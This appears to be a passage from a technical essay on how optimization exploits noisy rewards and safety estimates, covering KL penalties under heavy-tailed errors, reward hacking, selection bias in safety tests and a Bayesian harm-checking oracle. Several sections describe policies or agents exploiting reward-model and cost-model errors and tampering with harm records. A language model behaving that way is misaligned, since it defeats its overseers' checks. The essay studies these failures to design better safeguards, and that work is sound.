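The tail probability of a heavy-tailed error falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are rare but much more likely than with a normal error. The table compares a normal error with one that follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled so that both have variance 1. The true value is normal in both cases.

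| Score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The two cases look the same at a score of 3. As scores rise further with the heavy-tailed error, the average true value falls back towards 0, because a normal true value is so unlikely to be large that nearly all of a very high score must be error. A search would find such scores, because about one option in 4,500 scores above 10 with this error.

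DRO that deducts the same amount from every score still ranks the option with a score of 20 first. A Bayesian who uses the correct error distribution gets the values in the table's last column and prefers an option that scores 3. A Bayesian who assumes normal errors halves the 20 and estimates that option's value at 10, which is about fifty times too high.

### KL penalties under heavy tails

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the KL penalty was still the most popular form of regularization in 2026. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. In that case, for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

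That policy acts almost exactly like the starting model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose it raises the probability of scores above t to 1/t, which adds at least about one point to the average reward. The next table shows the resulting divergence from the starting model when scores above t originally had probability 1/t³, and when scores were standard normal.

| t | New probability of scores above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, normal tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
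|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 500 | 1,000 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the extra reward shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value has a light tail, such a small divergence barely changes the true value, which ends up no better than the starting model's. With a normal tail, the divergence needed rises with t, so the KL penalty limits the extra reward.

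Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit if error and true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. Heavy-tailed errors cause problems for other optimization methods too. With such errors, and under slightly stronger conditions, picking at random among all answers that score above a very high threshold gives no more true value on average than picking at random among all answers.

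The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the budget, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, and they worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models (1.4 and 7 billion parameters). The smaller model's scores for random text and the larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, and the strings were so improbable that using the best one 1 percent of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

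Yet Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent, and they show with an example that light-tailed error can then still cause failure. In their example, the true value is standard normal. Scores have a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every true value, but very high scores come almost entirely from the middling options, because only their scores are noisy. The average true value of the top scorers tends to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because options with true values near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score. With either limit, the average true value stops growing as scores rise.

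Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, take up the dependent case. If value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value behind a high score m is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When the variances are equal, this is one half regardless of the covariance. If the true value varies more than the error, the expected true value always rises with the score. They then construct a heavy-tailed case in which the average option is worth 1 and large errors tend to come with low true values. When the error's tail falls like 1/x², options that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001, and a lighter tail of 1/x³ reduces this to about 0.000001. The damage therefore depends on both the tail and whether the features that the reward model overrates are themselves bad,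 as padding and flattery often are.

A different penalty can close the gap that Kwa and colleagues found. The chi-squared column in the table rises with t, so a chi-squared budget rules out the policies that a KL budget allows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + chi-squared). For a class of heavy tails lighter than any power of t, a fixed Rényi budget keeps the possible reward finite. In the paper's experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, proxy and gold rewards agreed better under higher-order Rényi penalties than under KL. Chi-squared also fails if the tail falls only like 1/t^1.5, so that the reward has infinite variance, because the chi-squared divergence of the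 policies that a KL budget allows then shrinks to zero too.

### Proxies that correlate with the truth

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that people choose a proxy, such as average speed for good traffic, to work in the situations they have in mind, not in every conceivable one. They therefore define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

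This definition allows errors of any size in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Some earlier work on robust decisions instead assumed that the proxy's error never exceeds a fixed limit. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in realistic cases of reward hacking, such as the blocked on-ramps, the error has no such limit.

Their main theorem turns the correlation into a penalty. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The difference "proxy minus r times true reward" then has variance 1 − r², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far a new policy can raise its average. Rearranging gives

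true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. The bound holds for every true reward with that correlation, so it works like DRO over a set of reward functions. Unlike a radius based on sampling noise, 1 − r² does not shrink as data accumulate, and it includes systematic errors on the base policy's behaviour.

In the example with three answers, r is 0.82. The policy with the highest lower bound gives answer 1 in 92.5 percent of cases and answer 3 in the rest. The lower bound on its gain in quality is 0.08, and the real gain is 0.12, which brings quality to 0.86. The best KL penalty brings quality to only 0.82.

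To use the bound, a designer has to know r, which means measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Absolute continuity is again a condition, so the new policy must do only things that the base policy sometimes does. A language model formally meets this condition because it gives almost any text some tiny probability, but for very unusual text the penalty is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee.

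Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings: traffic, a language model, a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignores political costs, insulin dosing with a proxy that puts too much weight on the price of insulin, and a toy world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. A penalty on actions compares what the policies do in each situation, and a penalty on occupancy also compares how often they reach it.

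| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty always produced a worse policy than the base policy. For insulin, nearly all of the improvement over the usual penalty came from comparing occupancy, because slightly smaller doses each time can add up to dangerous glucose levels. Switching from KL to chi-squared helped little there and much more in the tomato world. For a chatbot that gives one reply, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing actions. Chi-squared did better than KL by 0.13 in that case, but the spread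 between the KL runs was 0.27, so the result is weak evidence for changing the usual penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty strength by the true reward it produced, which a real designer cannot observe throughout training. The penalties made policies safer but limited their true reward. In the pandemic simulator, a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65, far above any policy trained with a penalty.

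### Can a prior cure the curse?

People who rank charities have argued for years about whether Bayesian shrinkage solves the optimizer's curse or only hides it. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes the optimistic view that the correction is straightforward. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a recent post by the blogger titotal, shows that the correction works well when its inputs are right, but that those inputs are hard to get.

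The simulation has 30 charities whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half have solid estimates, with a standard error of 50, and half have speculative ones, with a standard error of 200. Picking the highest raw estimate selects a speculative charity 93 percent of the time, and the choice is usually wrong. Picking the highest estimate among the solid charities saves nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage, which multiplies solid estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2 before picking the highest, saves even more lives and selects a solid charity 90 percent of the time.

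A real evaluator doesn't know the 100 or the 200. Errors may also be correlated or heavy-tailed, and a second round of scrutiny may already have removed some of the luck from some estimates. titotal adds that errors need not come from chance, since bad assumptions and arithmetic mistakes also push options up a ranking. A correction built on guesses adds its own errors, which could make the ranking worse.

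Sceptics go further and argue that for poorly understood causes no prior is defensible, and that several reasonable ones can favour different options. For example, suppose an analyst wants to pick the coin with the highest heads rate from a set of 101. One is known to land heads 60 percent of the time. The other 100 are fair, but the analyst does not know this, considers every heads rate equally likely for them, and flips each one four times. At least one of them will almost certainly land heads all four times, giving it a posterior mean of 5/6. The analyst has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but picks a coin expected to land heads 83 percent of the time that actually does so 50 percent of the time. The sceptics prefer options that look good under several models, and would put more effort into gathering evidence.

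Defenders reply that this is a complaint about a bad prior, and that every way of choosing rests on assumptions. Counting how many models favour an option also gives a noisy score, so picking the option with the highest count reintroduces the curse. The coin example also supports them. Under the analyst's prior, about 20 of the 100 coins should land heads four times, but only about 6 will. The analyst could therefore tell from the results that the prior is wrong and correct it with empirical Bayes.

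Defenders and sceptics of shrinkage disagree largely about what "cure" means. Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment calculated under the analyst's prior and noise model, but actual outcomes may still disappoint on average. Defenders are right that every other method has this limitation too. It matters most where data are thin, as sceptics rightly point out, because estimates then depend mostly on the prior and few outcomes are available to check it.

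Even a large collection of options reveals only some errors. If whoever recorded the flips had missed some tails for every coin, the results would look just like those of coins that favour heads, and empirical Bayes would give the wrong prior with high confidence. Finding that error requires knowing how the flips were recorded. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes a correction of this kind for programmes that treat children for intestinal worms. The estimated effect on later income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment, and some critics find it implausibly large, so GiveWell multiplies it by 0.13. titotal warns against adding a general correction for the optimizer's curse on top of this one, because the two would deduct for the same lucky result twice.

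## Choosing policies by noisy safety estimates

Developers often set a limit on harm as well as seeking a high reward. They estimate how often each policy causes harm, discard those above the limit, and deploy the remaining policy with the highest estimated reward. This selection biases the estimates of harm too. A policy can pass because it is safe or because its tests happened to go well, so policies whose tests understated their risk are overrepresented among those that pass.

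Marks (2013) describes the general effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*. When someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a threshold, that estimate is too high on average. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this can happen with a single option. When someone accepts a policy because its estimated harm is below a limit, the estimate is too low on average.

### Twenty policies and a limit of 2 percent

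Suppose a developer tests 20 policies 200 times each and accepts any policy with at most 4 harmful outcomes (2 percent). Every policy has a true harm rate of 3 percent. Each has a 28 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 99.9 percent. The policies that pass have an average measured harm rate of 1.6 percent, about half the true rate.

The bias does more damage if higher-reward policies also tend to be riskier. Suppose ten of the policies have a true harm rate of 1 percent and the other ten 3 percent. If reward is unrelated to risk, the highest-reward policy that passes is one of the riskier ten about 22 percent of the time. If the riskier policies all have higher rewards than the safer ones, this rises to 96 percent, because only one of the ten needs to pass by luck. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn against this procedure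 of picking the most aggressively optimized policy that still looks safe.

A stricter developer could require a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the harm rate to be below 2 percent. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is 1.5 percent after no harmful outcomes in 200 trials and 2.35 percent after one, so a policy passes only if it has no harmful outcomes. To cover all 20 policies at once, the developer can allow each bound a 0.25 percent chance of error instead of 5 percent. The bound is then 2.95 percent even with no harmful outcomes, so no policy can pass. The table shows the probability that at least one policy passes.

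| Test | All true rates 0.5% | All true rates 2% | All true rates 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4 harmful outcomes | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 95% bound for each policy | Almost 100% | 30% | 4% |
| Bound corrected for 20 policies | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The corrected test needs at least 297 trials per policy, all of them harmless. A policy with a true harm rate of 0.5 percent gets through 297 trials without causing harm only 23 percent of the time.

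Holm's method makes the correction less strict. It compares the strongest result with an error limit of 5 percent divided by 20, the next with 5 percent divided by 19, and so on until one fails. This doesn't help here, because even a clean record fails the first step, but it helps with more data. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) used it in *StepCOPS* to choose among 24 language-model configurations. Three judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the aim was to find a high floor, meaning a score that at least 90 percent of a configuration's answers would reach. They used 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration and 2,500 fresh prompts to test it.

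The floor certified for the chosen configuration was valid in 96.4 percent of 500 repetitions, against a target of 95 percent. Holm's method certified 10.8 configurations on average, compared with 7.4 when the permitted error was divided equally. The configuration with the best average score ranked only 18th by its lower tail, so choosing by the average would have missed its bad answers. The guarantee covers the judges' scores but, as Shihab and colleagues state, not real harm.

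### Robust chance constraints

A chance constraint requires a decision to be safe with at least a given probability. The distributionally robust version requires this under every distribution in the ambiguity set:

maximize the reward of x, subject to Q(x is unsafe) ≤ ε for every Q in 𝒜.

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) shows how to compute the worst case for a Wasserstein set. The worst distribution is found by moving observations into the unsafe region, starting with the closest, until the total distance moved reaches the radius times the number of observations.

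For example, a dam operator wants to keep the water high to generate power, but heavy rain could make the dam overflow. At one water level, none of 200 past storms would have caused an overflow, but the four worst would have done so with 1, 2, 3 and 4 more centimetres of rain. A radius of 0.03 centimetres allows a total of 6 extra centimetres across the 200 storms, enough for the three closest to cause an overflow, so the worst-case probability of overflow is 1.5 percent. A radius of 0.05 centimetres adds the fourth storm and raises the probability to 2 percent. Unlike a count of past overflows, this calculation takes near misses into account.

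All water levels face the same rain. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution of rainfall, every level that passes meets the limit, including the one the operator chooses, no matter how many levels are tested. *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers* (2023) sets the radius on this basis, so that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. As with reward estimates, this radius can be very large when many quantities are uncertain. If the radius is instead made smaller to improve performance, this proof that the chosen level meets the limit no longer applies.

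The 20 policies in the earlier example share no common factor like rainfall. Each has its own unknown harm rate, and a set that covers all 20 rates with 95 percent probability has to be about as wide as the corrected bounds. Robust optimization therefore still requires more trials.

Chen and colleagues explain that with a KL set, the robust constraint is the same as an ordinary one with a stricter limit. For example, at a radius of 0.0039, a limit of 2 percent on the observed harm rate becomes a limit of 1 percent. A policy with no observed harm passes at any radius, because the usual KL set excludes outcomes missing from the data. But a policy whose true harm rate is 3 percent has a 54 percent chance of showing no harm in 20 trials.

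### When the limit itself is a learned model

The dam operator knows how much rain causes an overflow, but engineers often have to estimate such a limit with a model trained on simulations. An optimizer can then find designs that the model wrongly accepts. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) reports that this often happens and adds a safety margin calibrated on held-out data. The method's guarantee assumes that the calibration and the optimizer's choice are conditionally independent.

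*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a safety margin that works on random designs can fail on designs chosen by an optimizer. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a design has two features, u and v, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is safe if u + v is at most 1, but the learned model ignores u and requires only that v be at most 1. The model's error is u, so a margin of 0.9 covers 90 percent of random designs and tightens the requirement to v ≤ 0.1. An optimizer rewarded for increasing both features picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is unsafe because u + v is 1.1. A 99 percent margin also fails, because the optimizer picks u = 1 and v = 0.01.

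They found the same problem in simulations of a membrane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. Without a margin, the optimizer's designs broke the true limit in 48.8, 36.6 and 50.7 percent of cases, respectively. A margin that covered about 90 percent of random designs reduced these rates only to 48.5, 35.2 and 48.5 percent. In a related test, such a margin covered as few as 17 percent of the optimizer's designs. It covered more of the random designs that were equally close to the limit, so most of the failure came from how the optimizer chose designs, not from a model that was inaccurate everywhere near the limit.

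Their remedy is to calibrate on the designs the optimizer returns. For each of 40 margins, they ran the whole procedure on 300 new problems and certified the margin if at most 19 of the resulting designs broke the true limit. This threshold was strict enough to ensure, with at least 95 percent confidence, that no certified margin had a true violation rate above 12 percent. On further problems, none of the 22 certified margins they checked had a violation rate above 5 percent, while the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13 and 20 percent. This is strong evidence for testing chosen designs directly, but selecting and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs.

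### Keeping a separate safety test

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes "Seldonian" learning algorithms, which use one part of the data to pick a candidate and another to test it by computing an upper bound on its harm. If the bound exceeds the user's limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found". As with sample splitting for rewards, the search cannot bias the test because it never uses the test data.

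In the example with 20 policies, suppose the developer uses 2,000 of the 4,000 trials to pick a candidate and the rest to test it. The candidate passes a 95 percent test for the 2 percent limit if it has at most 29 harmful outcomes. A candidate with a true harm rate of 1 percent passes 98 percent of the time, whereas the developer could not certify any policy using the corrected bounds with the same total number of trials. If every policy is at or above the limit, the candidate has at most about a 4 percent chance of passing, however the developer picked it.

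This protection holds for only one use of the test data. If the developer keeps testing new candidates on the same data until one passes, selection bias returns. If ten candidates are at the limit and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could safely improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

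Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same design to language models. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then maximize the reward subject to

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit.

K is larger than a single confidence bound would require because training reuses the same data many times. The left side of the constraint has the same form as DRO with a small KL or chi-squared set. The constraint only makes the model more likely to pass the safety test that follows, which uses held-out prompts to compute an upper bound on the model's average cost. If that bound is valid, the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most the permitted error. This guarantee does not depend on the constraint.

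Chittepu and colleagues permitted an error rate of 10 percent and found no unsafe model in 30 trials. That result only just supports the guarantee, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. In single runs at five different limits, their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no margin or final test, missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more helpful in 55 percent of cases and Safe RLHF's more helpful in 30 percent. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29 percent.

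The main weakness of this approach is the cost model. Training and testing both use it, so a language model that learns to exploit its errors will also get low costs on the held-out prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also train the cost model only on comparisons, so its costs, like a reward model's scores, have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to any fixed level of real harm.

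A separate test also needs many samples when the acceptable risk is very small. To show with 95 percent confidence that harm occurs less than once in a million answers, a developer needs about 3 million answers without any harm. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead search for likely harmful answers to a prompt and compute a lower bound on their total probability. This bound can prove that a model exceeds the acceptable risk, even when harm is too rare to find by ordinary sampling, but it cannot prove that a model is safe.

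Prinster and colleagues avoid a separate test by starting from a policy already known to be safe. They cap how much more often the new policy may take any action than the safe policy does, and raise the cap step by step. At each step they reweight the safe policy's data to get a cautious estimate of the new policy's risk, and they stop before the first cap at which this estimate exceeds the limit. Their theorem covers the policy chosen this way, but it limits harm only on average over data sets, with an extra allowance for how much one data point can change the cap. It also assumes that the situations the policy faces do not change.

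In a simulated search for biological sequences, more than 80 percent of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept this rate under control, and moderate limits led to slightly better sequences, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. So a safety limit need not reduce reward, although here infeasible proposals were also useless for the search.

### A cautious Bayesian bound on harm

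Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose checking each action just before an AI system takes it. The check considers many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior probability based on the data so far, and blocks the action if a plausible theory predicts too much harm. Suppose three theories make these predictions about an action:

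| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 1% | 0.0008 |
| C | 0.02 | 20% | 0.0040 |

The posterior average is 0.57 percent, so the action would pass a limit of 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues' first rule uses the theory with the largest product, C, which predicts a 20 percent risk, so the rule blocks the action. They prove that if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, this rule never understates the true risk once there is enough data, but they do not say how much is enough.

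The second rule allows the data to depend on earlier actions. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk under any remaining theory. The rule drops C and gives a bound of 1 percent when α = 0.05, but keeps C and gives a bound of 20 percent when α = 0.01. The remaining theories act as an ambiguity set, which grows as α gets smaller.

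The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 20 is therefore at most 5 percent. If α is less than 0.05 times the true theory's prior probability, the set contains the true theory at all times with at least 95 percent probability. When it does, the bound holds for every possible action at once, so it still holds after selecting the most rewarding action that passes.

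The posterior average also remains valid after selection if the prior is right, for the same reason that Bayesian shrinkage does. In the example, such actions would cause harm 0.57 percent of the time across the cases that the prior describes. The cautious bound instead gives protection in the particular case where C is true. It still requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability, and the lower that probability is, the smaller α has to be.

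This makes the guarantee hard to meet without giving up reward, even in a toy problem. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses among ten actions to earn rewards, where a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion. With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 95 percent guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the second rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, the rule rarely blocked an action, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the rule's results were similar to those of the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

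The simulations also show that a high overall success rate can be misleading. With a large α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but it was usually too low for actions with a true 50 percent chance of harm. Most of its successes came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

Bengio and colleagues describe how to limit this overcaution as an open problem. With a realistic number of theories, it is also hard to compute the posterior and find the most cautious plausible theory, and a complete theory of the world may be too large to use. Someone also has to define harm, probably in ordinary language that allows several interpretations. Until the recording fails, data cannot distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts only recorded harm. A small α keeps both theories in the set, so the check could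 block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided tampering is a harm under the true theory.

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and the proof does not cover its errors. An agent that searches for rewarding actions could learn to find those whose risk the network underestimates, which would reintroduce the selection bias.
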